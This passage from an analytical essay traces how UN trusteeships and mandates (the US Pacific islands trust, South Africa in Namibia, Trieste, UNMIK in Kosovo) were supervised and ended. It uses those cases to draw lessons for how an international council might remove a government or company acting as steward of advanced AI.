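| Original Article 15: no change or termination without American consent | 8 | 0 | 3 |
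| The agreement as a whole | 11 | 0 | 0 |

The Soviet Union cast the only vote for its amendment, which even Poland opposed. The Polish text came closer to passing but fell three votes short. Australia, Belgium and Britain cast the three votes against it. They were trustees themselves and had their own reasons to dislike vague language about termination. The United States abstained on all three amendments but voted for its own Article 15. Without the American vote, the article would still have had exactly the seven votes it needed.

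The Soviet Union could have vetoed Article 15 or the whole agreement, but it abstained on the article and voted for the agreement. A veto would have gained it little, since American forces would have stayed on the islands anyway, without any duty to report to the UN.

### What a council without a veto could have done

Article 15 of the trusteeship agreement and the Security Council veto each protected the United States from removal. Even if the Charter had given nobody a veto, a vote by seven members to dismiss the United States for neglecting the islanders would have had no legal effect under Article 15 without American consent. If Gromyko's amendment had passed and the veto had stayed, the United States could have vetoed its own dismissal.

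The Council could have validly dismissed the United States only if both the veto and the consent clause had been gone, and even then it would have needed a way to make the American navy leave. Hara lists the veto, the closed areas and the consent clause among the protections that gave the United States exclusive control for as long as it wanted. The evidence from 1947 suggests that the United States would have needed the veto only if the other protections had failed.

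The order matters for AI because most reform proposals concentrate on the veto. A government that already controlled the most capable AI could agree to a council with no vetoes and still be impossible to remove if the founding treaty required its consent to any change to the terms. It could insist on such a clause by threatening not to sign, as Austin did, because without a treaty it would keep the AI.

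The other governments would be stronger if they negotiated before anyone had such a system, or if they obtained a promise to renegotiate, as the founders of Intelsat did. They might also have something the leading state needed, such as chips or electricity. The United States needed little from the Council in 1947 beyond its approval.

### The ten trusts without a veto

The UN established eleven trust territories, and only the Pacific islands were a strategic area. The General Assembly supervised the other ten, which included Tanganyika under Britain, Ruanda-Urundi under Belgium and New Guinea under Australia. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1946–47, the Trusteeship Council assisted the Assembly and decided by simple majority. States that administered trust territories held half its seats. If the veto were the main thing keeping a trustee in place, the trustees of the other ten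 territories should have been much easier to remove than the United States.

Other trustees were probably not much easier to remove. Article 79 of the Charter requires the states directly concerned, including the state that held the mandate, to agree on the terms of a trusteeship and any change to them. Hodgson told the Council that Australia, Belgium and New Zealand would each have to consent before the Assembly could modify their agreements. El-Khouri described the eight agreements that the Assembly had approved by then as having two parties, the Assembly and the trustee.

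Hodgson was defending his own government's position in New Guinea, so his account deserves somewhat less weight. Article 79 supports him on alterations, but it doesn't mention termination. A determined majority in the Assembly might have argued that it could end a trust for serious misconduct without the trustee's agreement. But nobody in the debate gave an example of an Assembly trust that could be ended this way, and Gromyko had good reason to mention one.

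The Pacific agreement gave the United States advantages that most other trustees lacked, including preferential treatment for its citizens and companies. The United States could also have vetoed a Security Council resolution criticizing it, whereas Belgium or Britain could only try to outvote their critics in the Assembly.

Even this difference shrank in practice. After some disagreement about Article 83, the Security Council adopted a resolution in March 1949 that had the Trusteeship Council handle reports, petitions and visits for the Pacific islands, as it did for the other territories. The Trusteeship Council reported its findings to the Security Council, and the United Nations' commentary records no further Security Council decisions under Article 83.

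The Assembly eventually dismissed one governing state that refused to leave, South Africa in South-West Africa, but that territory was still under its League of Nations mandate and had never had a trusteeship agreement.

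## What happened under the Pacific trust, and how did it end?

The United States governed the Pacific islands as trustee for more than forty years. It exploded nuclear weapons on two of the atolls, and fallout made some of the islanders ill. No government appears to have formally proposed removing it as trustee. The veto became important in the 1980s, when the United States itself wanted to end the trust and the Soviet Union was expected to block the move. President Reagan declared the trust over for most of the islands anyway, and the Security Council agreed four years later.

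### Supervision by the Trusteeship Council

In a March 1949 resolution, the Security Council gave the Trusteeship Council routine supervision of the islands' political, economic, social and educational affairs, and kept questions of security for itself. Under the terms recorded in the UN Security Council's *Four Hundred and Fifteenth Meeting* (1949), the Trusteeship Council would handle reports and petitions and write the questionnaire on which the United States based its annual report.

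Poland had proposed that the Security Council do the work itself and ask for help only after looking at each task separately. Warren Austin, still the American representative, replied that the Security Council had no facilities for judging schools or economic development, while the Trusteeship Council did this constantly for other territories. He also promised that the Security Council would keep the power to make final decisions.

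Eight members voted for the resolution and none against, with the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Egypt abstaining. The Soviet representative accepted the arrangement for the Pacific but disliked that the text would also cover any strategic territory the UN might create later. He could have vetoed the resolution, but he abstained, which let the daily supervision of an American territory pass to a body where the Soviet Union had no veto and few allies.

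The United States had no veto in the Trusteeship Council either, but it hardly needed one, since administering states held half the seats. As the other trusts ended, the Council shrank, and by 1986 its only members were the five permanent members of the Security Council, the states that held vetoes there. China did not take part until 1989, which left the United States, Britain and France with three of the four votes. The law professor Harry Prince (1989), in *The United States, The United Nations, and Micronesia*, points out that the Council's membership no longer met the Charter's requirement of equal numbers of administering and non-administering states.

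Each year American officials presented their report in New York, usually with island leaders, and answered questions. A drafting committee, made up of Britain and France until 1992, then wrote the conclusions. The United Nations commentary on the trust's last years records 212 written petitions and 35 petitioners who spoke in person, many of them about war damage or the future of the islands. The Trusteeship Council generally took note of a complaint and referred the petitioner to what members had said about it during the session.

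This had some value because islanders and their lawyers could criticize the trustee directly and on the record, in front of its main rival. But the Trusteeship Council could only make recommendations. Prince found that the Security Council published the Trusteeship Council's reports but appears never to have acted on them.

### The nuclear tests and the petition of 1954

The United States tested nuclear weapons at Bikini and Eniwetok, the two atolls it had closed to UN visitors without discussion in the Security Council. Between 1946 and 1958 it exploded 67 nuclear devices in the Marshall Islands, all but two after the trusteeship began.

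On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini that was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik. People on Rongelap drank contaminated water because nobody had warned them not to. Within weeks a group of Marshallese leaders petitioned the UN, describing burns, nausea and hair loss and asking for an immediate end to the tests. If the tests could not stop, they wanted the Americans to move people to a safe distance beforehand, teach them how to protect themselves, and pay for what they lost.

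The petitioners were also losing land to the tests, and they feared losing more. But they did not reject the United States as trustee. Apart from these complaints, they wrote, its administration was the most agreeable they could remember. The previous administrations had been Japanese, German and Spanish.

The Trusteeship Council considered the petition that July. It recommended precautions and compensation but did not ask the United States to stop testing, and it left the United States to judge whether world peace and security required more tests. The United States exploded 17 more devices in the islands in 1956 and more than 30 in 1958.

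A majority of the Trusteeship Council's members accepted the trustee's judgment about its own weapons. The veto can't explain this outcome, since no member had one there. The 1949 division of labour also limited the Council. It could discuss burns and lost land, but the programme that caused them was a security matter, which only the Security Council could decide. If anyone had raised the tests in the Security Council, the United States could have vetoed a resolution against them.

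A removal body for AI stewards could easily end up with the same gap. If an expert panel heard complaints about a steward and a council of great powers decided anything involving national security, most of the worst things a steward could do with advanced AI would fall to the council. The panel would collect the evidence, but someone would have to persuade the council, where the steward's patron has a veto, to look at it.

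### Why nobody moved to remove the trustee

The Soviet Union was the trustee's harshest critic and had tried in 1947 to give the Security Council the power to end the trust. By May 1986 it was accusing the United States of breaking up the territory, wrecking its agriculture and turning it into a military springboard. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Report of the Trusteeship Council to the Security Council* (1986) summarizes these charges. The Soviet representative ended by asking for full compliance with the trusteeship agreement and independence for the islands as a single state, but he did not ask for a different trustee.

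A motion to remove the United States would have been nearly pointless, given its veto, the consent clause and its forces on the islands. Nobody needed to test these protections to know they existed, so the lack of a motion doesn't show whether the veto was a powerful deterrent or made no difference.

The ten trusts under the General Assembly, where no state had a veto, are better evidence. Jonathan Weisgall, a lawyer for the people of Bikini, reviewed how they ended in a speech recorded in the UN Trusteeship Council's *Verbatim Record of the Sixteen Hundred and Twenty-Sixth Meeting* (1987). He said the Assembly ended all ten by resolution, and each resolution stated that the administering state agreed. If he was right, no UN trustee ever lost a territory against its will, with or without a veto.

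The ten trusteeships that ended peacefully are still weak evidence of how the Assembly would have treated a trustee that refused to give up its territory. Most of these trustees were giving up their colonies anyway, and none had tested hydrogen bombs in a trust territory. We also can't tell from the record how the Security Council would have treated a trustee with allies but no veto.

The Pacific case shows that exposing the harm a trustee causes is not always enough to remove it. The fallout of 1954 was world news and the victims used their right to petition, but the trustee kept its position and its test site.

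### A trustee that wanted to finish

By the mid-1980s the islands had split into four governments, and each had negotiated its future political status with the United States. The Northern Mariana Islands chose to become a commonwealth under American sovereignty. The Marshall Islands, the Federated States of Micronesia and Palau chose free association, in which a country governs itself but leaves its defence to another state by agreement.

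The United States offered generous funding but held firm on defence. *Terminating Trusteeship for the Federated States of Micronesia* (Boneparth and Wilkinson, 1995) describes a clause that requires the Marshall Islands and the Federated States to refrain from anything that the United States, after consulting them, judges incompatible with its responsibility for their defence. The United States could also keep other countries' forces out. It would therefore stop being trustee but keep most of what its military had wanted from the islands in 1945. It would also gain sovereignty over the Northern Marianas, which had been part of the trust territory.

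In May 1986 all four governments told the Trusteeship Council that they wanted the trust to end. Australia, New Zealand and five other Pacific states supported them, and Britain called the Soviet accusations baseless. On May 28 the Council voted three to one, with the Soviet Union against, that the United States had satisfactorily met its obligations and that ending the agreement was appropriate.

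At that point the United States still seemed to be planning to go to the Security Council. A State Department official had told Congress so in April. During the May session Janet McCoy, the American High Commissioner who ran the territory, described the Trusteeship Council's task as certifying to the Security Council that the conditions for ending the trust had been met. The Trusteeship Council's resolution mentioned the Security Council's responsibility for strategic areas.

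But a Soviet veto looked certain. On November 3, 1986, without asking the Security Council, Reagan proclaimed that the trusteeship agreement was no longer in effect for the Marshall Islands, the Federated States or the Northern Marianas. Palau stayed under the trust because it had not finished approving its own agreement.

Prince observes that the veto that had made the Security Council attractive in 1945 now worked against the United States. Because the trust had no expiry date, any permanent member could keep it going against the wishes of the trustee and most of the islanders.

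This is the reverse of the worry about AI stewards, and a treaty would have to deal with both. Suppose a joint AI project has done its job and its members want to close it and divide up the computers. If any great power can veto the closure, one government could keep the project open to extract concessions, or because it wants its rivals to keep having to submit reports.

A steward may also act less innocently, declaring its mandate fulfilled because that is easier than fighting removal. The Soviet Union essentially accused the United States of doing this. A company holding advanced AI in trust for humanity could announce that the dangerous period was over, sign contracts with the governments that wanted them, and keep running the same data centres without a supervisor. A council that could remove the steward but had no say over ending the mandate would then have nothing to vote on. A veto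 over closure is a real safeguard against this, provided that someone other than the steward's patron holds it.

### Was the Security Council's approval necessary?

The consent clause in the trusteeship agreement left open whether American consent was enough to end the trust. The Charter required the Security Council to approve any "alteration or amendment" of the agreement, but did not mention termination.

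Prince argues that the Security Council had to approve the end of the trust, and he reports that every scholar he found who had studied the question agreed. He reads "alteration" as including termination, since it would be absurd for the Charter to require the Council's approval for small changes but not for ending the trust. All the other trusts had ended with the General Assembly's approval. The 1949 resolution did not help the United States, because it delegated routine supervision and left final authority with the Security Council.

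His best evidence is Austin's statement to the Security Council in March 1947 that the agreement was a contract between the United States and the Council, and that "no amendment or termination can take place without the approval of the Security Council". Austin also offered a compromise text requiring both parties to agree, and withdrew it only after the other proposals had failed. At the time this doctrine protected the United States, because the Council could not end the trust alone, but forty years later it meant that the United States could not do so either.

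The American government had accepted this for decades. But when Marshall Islanders sued over the nuclear tests, the government's lawyers told the court it was unclear whether Austin had misspoken or had wrongly assumed that the Charter required the Council's approval. Prince calls this disingenuous. Austin had a week to prepare his answer, he was acting on instructions, and Congress had an account of the debate when it approved the agreement.

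The government's case was stronger on substance than on procedure. The islanders had voted, UN missions had observed the vote, and their elected leaders wanted the trust to end. The State Department had told Congress that it did not want any nation or bloc to be able to deny the islanders the status they had chosen. Prince himself cites a loose precedent. Syria and Lebanon left their League of Nations mandates without any formal decision by the League or the UN, as other states gradually recognized them and the UN admitted them as members.

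American diplomats avoided the legal question where they could. When Weisgall told the Trusteeship Council in May 1987 that the trust was still in force, the American representative, Patricia Byrne, replied that the matter was no longer before the council and that she could not imagine a clearer statement than the previous year's vote. Weisgall's clients had a stake in the answer. The agreement with the Marshall Islands settled the islanders' claims over the tests for $150 million, and the people of Bikini were suing for compensation in an American court. In one such case, the judge decided that the trust had ended in effect, though not in law, and that the agreement was in force.

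I think Prince is right about the law. The clause about American consent reads naturally as a condition for ending the trust, not as permission for the United States to end it alone, and Austin explained it that way when the Council adopted it. But the need for Council approval doesn't mean a Soviet refusal would have been justified. Prince's remedy for a bad veto was to ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, a formal but nonbinding ruling on a legal question. The General Assembly or the Trusteeship Council, where no state had a veto, could have requested one. The United States never tried this.

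Bypassing the Council also had a downside for some of the islanders. Prince wanted the Council to review compensation for the tests, the land the United States had taken for missile testing at Kwajalein, and the pressure on Palau to accept nuclear-armed ships, and to approve the trust's end only on better terms. The review might have produced very little, given the American veto, but it would have been the one time the United States, as trustee, needed something from the Council that supervised it.

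### The Security Council's approval

Reagan's proclamation was effective within the United States but only partly effective abroad. Britain and France had voted in the Trusteeship Council that termination was appropriate, but they withheld diplomatic recognition from the new states until the Security Council acted. Boneparth and Wilkinson attribute this to concern for the Charter and fear of a precedent that might affect British and French territories. By August 1989 about a dozen countries, including Japan, Australia and China, had recognized the Federated States, but most had not.

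The end of the Cold War broke the deadlock. In late 1990 American diplomats raised the islands with Moscow during talks on other matters, and the Soviet Union agreed not to use its veto. In return the United States repeated its existing policy that it did not intend to build new bases there. Boneparth and Wilkinson, one of whom was a retired American ambassador, call this a fig leaf. If they are right, the Soviet Union gained almost nothing from four years of blocking.

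The last objection came from the governor of the Northern Marianas, who wrote to the Security Council opposing termination for his islands and asking for continued UN protection against unilateral American actions. His voters had chosen union with the United States by 78.8% in 1975, and the other Pacific governments largely ignored him. On December 22, 1990, the Council adopted Resolution 683 by fourteen votes to one. The resolution determined that the trusteeship agreement's objectives had been fully attained and that it no longer applied to the three territories. Cuba, which had no veto, voted against, citing the governor's letter among other reasons.

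| Territory | Status chosen | Vote in favour | Ended, according to the United States | Ended, according to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Mariana Islands | Commonwealth under American sovereignty | 78.8% (1975) | November 3, 1986 | December 22, 1990 |
| Federated States of Micronesia | Free association | 79% (1983) | November 3, 1986 | December 22, 1990 |
| Marshall Islands | Free association | 58% (1983) | October 21, 1986 | December 22, 1990 |
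| Palau | Free association | 68% (1993) | October 1, 1994 | November 10, 1994 |

The Security Council did not condemn the proclamation, and the United States would have vetoed any attempt to do so. The United States returned to the Council because the islands' governments needed recognition and UN membership, which Washington could not grant by itself. The Federated States and the Marshall Islands joined the UN in September 1991. By contrast, a government that controlled advanced AI and had its own chip factories and a large domestic market might decide that it did not need a council's approval.

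Palau took longer because its constitution restricted nuclear weapons, not because of the Soviet Union. The agreement with the United States allowed American nuclear-armed ships to visit, so it needed 75% of the vote to override the restriction. It won 62% in 1983, 66% in 1984 and 72% in February 1986. Voters lowered the threshold in 1992, and the agreement then passed in the eighth vote. The Security Council ended the last trust with Resolution 956 in November 1994.

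The votes took place under heavy pressure. Else Hammerich, a member of the European Parliament who observed the vote of December 1986, told the Trusteeship Council that the government had urged civil servants to campaign for a yes vote and to report colleagues who did otherwise. At one village meeting, a speaker warned that there would be no electricity without the agreement. Although Hammerich was a critic of the agreement, she found the polling itself mostly fair.

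Even so, a minority of voters in Palau, a country of about 15,000 people, held up the agreement for a decade. Reagan's proclamation bypassed the Soviet Union but did not cover Palau. The United States could claim to be carrying out the islanders' wishes against a hostile great power, but only once the islanders had agreed.

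## What happened when the United Nations did remove a trustee?

South Africa is the only trustee the UN removed against its will. It governed South West Africa, now Namibia, under a League of Nations mandate, which the General Assembly ended in October 1966 by 114 votes to two. South Africa ignored the decision and kept running the territory until March 1990, more than twenty-three years later.

South Africa had no permanent seat on the Security Council and so no veto, but its patrons Britain, France and the United States had both. None of the three voted against South Africa's legal removal as trustee. But between 1975 and 1987 Britain and the United States vetoed eight draft resolutions that would have backed the removal with binding sanctions, and France joined them in vetoing six.

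### A trustee that stopped reporting

South African troops captured South West Africa from Germany during the First World War. The League of Nations then gave the mandate for the territory to the British king, for the South African government to exercise on his behalf. According to the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion of 21 June 1971* (1971), the League's founding treaty, the Covenant, treated the well-being of the inhabitants as "a sacred trust of civilisation". South Africa had to send the League Council a yearly report, which a permanent commission examined, and from 1923 the inhabitants could send petitions.

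The mandate was in the weakest class, C, as was the mandate for the Pacific islands Japan governed. A state with a C mandate could govern the territory as an integral part of its own. South Africa's lawyers later suggested that in practice this was not far from annexation.

When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa promised to keep governing by the terms of the mandate. The same year it asked the General Assembly to approve its plan to absorb the territory. The Assembly refused and invited it to propose a trusteeship agreement instead. Every other state that still held a mandate either accepted trusteeship or offered its territory independence. In July 1949 South Africa wrote that it could see no real benefit in sending further reports.

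The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that the mandate was still in force and that South Africa had to report to the Assembly. Negotiations lasted from 1946 to 1959. The UN stopped asking for a trusteeship agreement and offered supervision no stricter than the League's, but South Africa refused any UN supervision.

Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, then sued South Africa. In July 1966 the Court ruled that they had no right of their own to enforce the mandate. It said that the trustee and the League's political bodies were supposed to settle disagreements about the trustee's conduct. That left the General Assembly, which had succeeded the League in this role, to deal with South Africa.

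### The vote of October 1966

On October 27, 1966, the Assembly adopted Resolution 2145, which declared that South Africa had failed in its obligations to the inhabitants and had "in fact, disavowed the Mandate". The resolution ended the mandate and placed the territory under the UN's direct responsibility.

South Africa had helped to prove the second charge three weeks earlier, when its representative told the Assembly that the mandate was no longer legally in force and that his country's right to govern came from military conquest.

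The original draft had the UN General Assembly take over South Africa's mandate, but an amendment changed this to ending it. According to the Assembly's record of the debate, one delegate objected that the Assembly would seem to have reached the same conclusion as South Africa. South Africa could then argue that, with no mandate left, the Assembly had no legal basis for the right it claimed. The Assembly ended the mandate despite this objection.

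Only South Africa and Portugal voted against, according to the UN General Assembly's *Question of South West Africa* (1966). Britain, France and Malawi abstained. The United States, the Soviet Union and China, whose seat the government in Taiwan then held, voted in favour.

The resolution would have passed even in a body with vetoes, since no permanent member voted against it. Britain and France might have voted differently if a no vote could have blocked it. In January 1970, the Security Council declared South Africa's presence in Namibia illegal by thirteen votes to none. Britain and France abstained, though either could have vetoed the declaration.

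The Assembly also set up a committee of fourteen states to recommend how to administer the territory, but its recommendations could not be carried out while South African officials and police were still there. South Africa called the resolution unconstitutional and contrary to international law, according to South African History Online's *UN ends SA mandate over South West Africa*. In 1969 the Security Council told South Africa to withdraw immediately, and later to withdraw by October 4. South Africa ignored both demands.

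### What the Court decided in 1971

In July 1970 the Council asked the International Court of Justice what legal consequences South Africa's continued presence had for other states. South Africa first argued that the request was invalid because two permanent members had abstained on it. The Court rejected this, citing the Council's long practice of not counting abstentions as vetoes.

South Africa also invoked the rule that a party to a dispute must abstain. The Court replied that the Council had put Namibia on its agenda as a "situation", and that the rule applies only once the Council has found that a dispute exists. If a council for AI stewards copied this rule, a member with a stake in the steward could still vote as long as the matter had not been classed as a dispute.

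France and South Africa argued that the Assembly had exceeded its powers in removing the trustee. Neither the Covenant nor the mandate had a clause about dismissing one. The Court treated the mandate as an international agreement and applied the ordinary law of treaties, under which one side may end an agreement after a material breach. A breach is material if a party repudiates the agreement or violates a provision essential to its purpose, and the Assembly had found both. The right to end an agreement for such a breach comes from general law, so it did not need to be written into the text.

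South Africa replied that President Wilson's draft of the Covenant would have let the inhabitants of a territory appeal for a different trustee, but the final text left this out. The Court thought Wilson had assumed that mandates were revocable and had merely proposed a special procedure. It also quoted a 1918 plan for the League by Jan Smuts, who became South Africa's prime minister the following year. Under that plan, a trustee could lose its mandate for "flagrant and prolonged abuse", though the Court admitted that Smuts had been writing about other territories.

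Another objection was that the League had worked by unanimity, so its Council could have revoked a mandate only with the trustee's agreement. The Court rejected this in one sentence, saying that "for obvious reasons, the consent of the wrongdoer" could not be a condition of removal for breach.

The Court's opinion probably would not have defeated the American consent clause in the Pacific trust. The Court was dealing with texts that did not mention removal, and it accepted in principle that an agreement might exclude the general right to terminate for breach. American lawyers could have argued that their clause did that. The opinion is therefore most useful against an AI steward whose founding documents do not address removal, while a steward that had bargained for a consent clause would have a much better case.

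South Africa wanted to submit evidence about the purposes of apartheid, its system of racial separation, and to hold a plebiscite on whether the inhabitants preferred its rule or the UN's. The Court refused both. It had already found in earlier rulings that South Africa was refusing supervision. The apartheid laws were public record, and the Court held that they violated the UN Charter whatever their intent or effects.

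Refusing supervision is a convenient ground for removal because it is easy to prove. If an AI company shut out its inspectors, a council could dismiss it without first agreeing on what its systems had done. But the council could use this ground only if the company had a clear duty to admit inspectors.

The decision about the plebiscite is harder to judge. The UN never asked the inhabitants whether they wanted South Africa removed, which is uncomfortable in a case about their interests. But South Africa proposed to supervise the vote jointly with the Court, and a vote to keep South Africa would have shown very little in a territory where it controlled where people could live, work and travel.

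The Court also answered the Dutch worry of 1947 that a trustee might escape its duties by breaking the rules. South Africa lost its rights but remained responsible for how it treated the inhabitants. The Court based this liability on "physical control of a territory", not on legal title. By the same principle, a dismissed AI steward that still had the data centres and the model files should answer for what the systems did until it handed them over.

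The judges advised by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia immediately, with the British and French judges dissenting. They also advised, by eleven to four, that UN members had to treat South Africa's presence as illegal and avoid dealings that implied it was legal or that supported it. States were not to sign treaties with South Africa about Namibia or send consuls there, but they could still recognize births, deaths and marriages that South African officials had registered, since ignoring those would only hurt the inhabitants.

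The Court acknowledged that calling a situation illegal "does not by itself put an end to it". It left the choice of further measures to the UN's political bodies, and only the Security Council, where South Africa's patrons had vetoes, could make them compulsory.

### Eight vetoed drafts

Dismissing a trustee usually takes two decisions, one to declare that its authority has ended and another to make it leave. In Namibia, the UN declared the trustee's authority over in 1966 and the Council confirmed this in 1970, with the patrons voting in favour or abstaining. The patrons began using their vetoes when other members tried to make the trustee leave.

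The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the UN's list of vetoes, records who blocked each draft. SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) gives the vote counts. The table lists the vetoed drafts alongside some of the resolutions that passed.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 27, 1966 | General Assembly ends the mandate | 114 | 2 | 3 | Adopted |
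| January 30, 1970 | Council declares South Africa's presence illegal | 13 | 0 | 2 | Adopted |
| June 6, 1975 | Sanctions | 10 | 3 | 2 | Vetoed by Britain, France and the US |
| January 30, 1976 | Council demands withdrawal and UN-supervised elections | 15 | 0 | 0 | Adopted |
| October 19, 1976 | Sanctions | 10 | 3 | 2 | Vetoed by Britain, France and the US |
| April 30, 1981 | Sanctions, in four separate drafts | 9 to 12 | 3 | 0 to 3 | All vetoed by Britain, France and the US |
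| November 15, 1985 | Sanctions | 12 | 2 | 1 | Vetoed by Britain and the US |
| April 9, 1987 | Sanctions | 9 | 3 | 3 | Vetoed by Britain and the US |

All eight drafts had the nine votes they needed, so each would have passed with the same votes in a council without vetoes. Three had exactly nine, so each of those would have failed if one supporter had abstained. Some elected members may also have voted yes because they knew a veto would mean they didn't have to carry out the sanctions. A council without vetoes would probably have adopted some of the eight, but perhaps not the harshest.

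In January 1976 the three patrons voted for a demand that South Africa leave Namibia, but in October they voted against a measure to enforce it. According to the UN Security Council (1976) record of the October meeting, France's representative said his government had already restricted arms deliveries to South Africa and then banned new contracts. He said France still wanted free elections in Namibia under UN supervision, an idea he credited to his own delegation. France had therefore chosen to stop selling weapons but would not let the Council make that binding on France and everyone else, so a later French government could drop the ban.

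The best argument for the vetoes is that they kept South Africa talking. From 1977 Britain, France and the United States, with Canada and West Germany, were negotiating with South Africa over a plan for Namibian independence, and sanctions in 1981 might have ended the talks. But this argument doesn't apply to the vetoes of 1975 and 1976, which came before the talks began. The 1981 vetoes may have saved the talks, but South Africa did not withdraw in the next seven years.

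South Africa's patrons did accept one binding measure. In November 1977, days after vetoing three broader drafts about South Africa itself, they voted for an arms embargo. The embargo was a response to apartheid and South Africa's military build-up, and it did not depend on whether South Africa left Namibia.

Sanctions might not have forced South Africa out of Namibia. The Council imposed them on the white-minority government of neighbouring Rhodesia from 1966, and that government lasted until 1979, partly because South Africa helped it trade. Without the veto, the Council could have used sanctions much earlier to press South Africa to leave Namibia, but South Africa might have endured them for years.

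### What made South Africa leave

The five Western governments drew up the plan for independence while they all sat on the Security Council. The Council adopted it in September 1978 as Resolution 435. It provided for a ceasefire, a UN force and UN officials in the territory, and an election under UN supervision. South Africa had accepted the Western proposal that spring, but then organized its own election for December.

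The Council condemned that election in advance and refused to recognize its results, by ten votes to none with the five Western members abstaining. South Africa held the election anyway, and the UN plan went unused for ten years.

During those years the argument over Namibia became part of a war in Angola, its northern neighbour, which had won independence from Portugal in 1975. Guerrillas of the South West Africa People's Organisation (SWAPO), which was fighting South African rule in Namibia, operated from Angola. South African forces repeatedly attacked across the border, and Cuba sent troops to defend the Angolan government. In August 1981 the United States vetoed a resolution on Angola's complaint about these attacks, and in June 1986 the United States and Britain vetoed another.

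The Reagan administration tied Namibia's independence to the departure of the Cubans. This gave South Africa a respectable reason to stay as long as the Cubans did, but it also meant that a deal would give South Africa something it wanted. By 1988 Cuban troops had moved close to the Namibian border, and the war had become expensive and was killing South African conscripts. The US Congress had also imposed trade sanctions on South Africa in 1986 over Reagan's objections, and a Security Council veto could not block those.

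On December 22, 1988, in New York, Angola, Cuba and South Africa agreed to carry out Resolution 435. In a separate agreement, Cuba and Angola set a timetable for the Cuban troops to go home. SWAPO won the UN-supervised election in November 1989, and Namibia became independent on March 21, 1990.

Historians mostly debate whether Cuba's army or American mediation did more to bring South Africa to sign, and they tend to give the UN's legal decision a smaller role. The timing supports this view, since South Africa had defied the decision for twenty-two years and agreed to leave when the war and the diplomacy changed.

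The legal decision probably did more to determine what replaced South African rule. In 1971 South Africa's representative told the Court that no legal provision prevented his country from annexing the territory. South Africa never formally annexed it, and other governments did not recognize the local administration that came out of the 1978 election South Africa held there. When South Africa was ready to leave, the UN already had a claim to supervise the handover and a plan for doing it. Without the votes of 1966 and 1970, South Africa might have been able to hand power to a government it had chosen.

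The duty not to deal with a removed trustee could work better against some AI stewards than it did against South Africa, which needed little from abroad to keep its police in Namibia. A company that rents its data centres, imports its chips and sells to foreign customers depends on other people's cooperation every day. If a council declared that the company had lost its mandate, any willing government could cut off its supplies without sending anyone to seize a building.

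A long delay would also do more harm with advanced AI. South Africa's hold on Namibia did not strengthen while the UN waited for it to leave, and it eventually weakened. A dismissed steward that kept control of advanced AI could spend those years building better systems, or making itself so useful to its patron that the patron would never abandon it.

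## What has the Security Council done with other offices it could fill or end?

South Africa and the United States were governments with armies in the territories they held in trust. The UN Security Council has also had a say over offices held by one person or a small staff, such as a governor, a civil administrator or a team of investigators. These offices are a better guide to what might happen to the director of a joint AI project, who would have no army and would depend on the terms of her appointment.

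The Council has seldom judged how well these officials did their jobs. When its members disagreed, what happened to the office usually depended on the default rule.

### The governor of Trieste

Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed the port of Trieste after the Second World War. The Allies' 1947 peace treaty with Italy made the city and its surroundings a Free Territory that belonged to neither country, and gave the Security Council the power to choose its governor.

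Under Article 11 of the statute of the Free Territory of Trieste, the Security Council would appoint a governor for a renewable five-year term after consulting Italy and Yugoslavia. The governor could not be a citizen of either country or of the territory. If the Council considered that he had failed to carry out his duties, it could suspend him and, after an investigation and a hearing, dismiss him. The article appears in New Zealand's parliamentary papers of 1947, digitized by the National Library of New Zealand.

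Neither the Pacific trusteeship agreement nor South Africa's mandate had a clause like this one, which set a ground for removal, allowed a quick suspension and gave the accused a chance to reply. But any permanent member could almost certainly have vetoed a dismissal under it.

A 1946 draft in the records of the US State Department required the Council to appoint a deputy governor before suspending the governor. That would have avoided a gap in authority, but also given a permanent member that backed the governor a second way to block the removal, by vetoing every proposed deputy.

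The Council never tested the clause because it never appointed a governor. In December 1946 the Soviet Union, the United States, France and Britain promised to do their utmost to select one "at the earliest possible date", according to a protocol quoted in a later UN record. They wanted him to take office on the day the treaty came into force. Almost seven years later, in October 1953, the Soviet representative wrote to the Council about the appointment, and the Council put it on the agenda again.

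While the post was empty, British and American officers governed the part of the territory that included the city, and the Yugoslav army governed the rest. In 1954 Italy and Yugoslavia divided the territory between them, largely along the boundary of the two zones.

A joint AI project could fail in the same way. If its founders could not agree on a first director, the government hosting the computers would probably run them in the meantime, and it would have little reason to hurry the choice. The founders would do better to agree on a director before moving any computers.

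### The mission that continues in Kosovo

In June 1999, after NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, the Council put Kosovo under international administration. Fourteen members voted for the plan and one abstained, according to the catalogue entry for its *Resolution 1244 (1999)*. The new UN mission, UNMIK, was to run the civil administration, maintain law and order, organize elections and hand over its powers as local institutions developed.

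*S/RES/1244 (1999)* set an initial period of twelve months for both the mission and the NATO-led force, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise" (paragraph 19). If the mandate had expired after a year, Russia or China could have ended the administration in 2000 by vetoing its renewal. Under the open-ended wording, they would need the consent of the United States, Britain and France to close it.

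The same wording now works against the United States. On October 20, 2026, Tammy Bruce, the deputy US representative to the UN, told the Council to close the mission. Zëri's *SHBA-ja godet fort në OKB* (2026) reports that she called it outdated and said it had many staff but no peacekeepers. She argued that the NATO-led force, the European Union and other organizations were better placed to do its remaining work.

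The United States had made the same case in April, when its representative said, "A mission that never ends is not a success story," according to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Kosovo*. Serbia, which does not recognize Kosovo's independence, called the mission indispensable, and China asked that it receive enough money and political support.

Russia doesn't recognize Kosovo either, and it benefits more concretely from the mission. Its small diplomatic office in Pristina, Kosovo's capital, operates under UNMIK's umbrella, outside the direct control of Kosovo's institutions, according to an Associated Press report carried by Albeu, *UN opposes Kosovo’s expulsion of two officials*. Closing the mission would end the office's present status, so Russia seems likely to veto closure.

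The United States might lose even without a veto. In April, China, Greece, Panama, Somalia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo all spoke in support of the mission's role. If Russia joined them, six members would be on that side, one short of the seven needed to defeat a motion without a veto. But Britain has moved closer to the American view. The UK government's *The UK calls on member states who have not yet done so* (2025) describes a strategic review of the mission as overdue.

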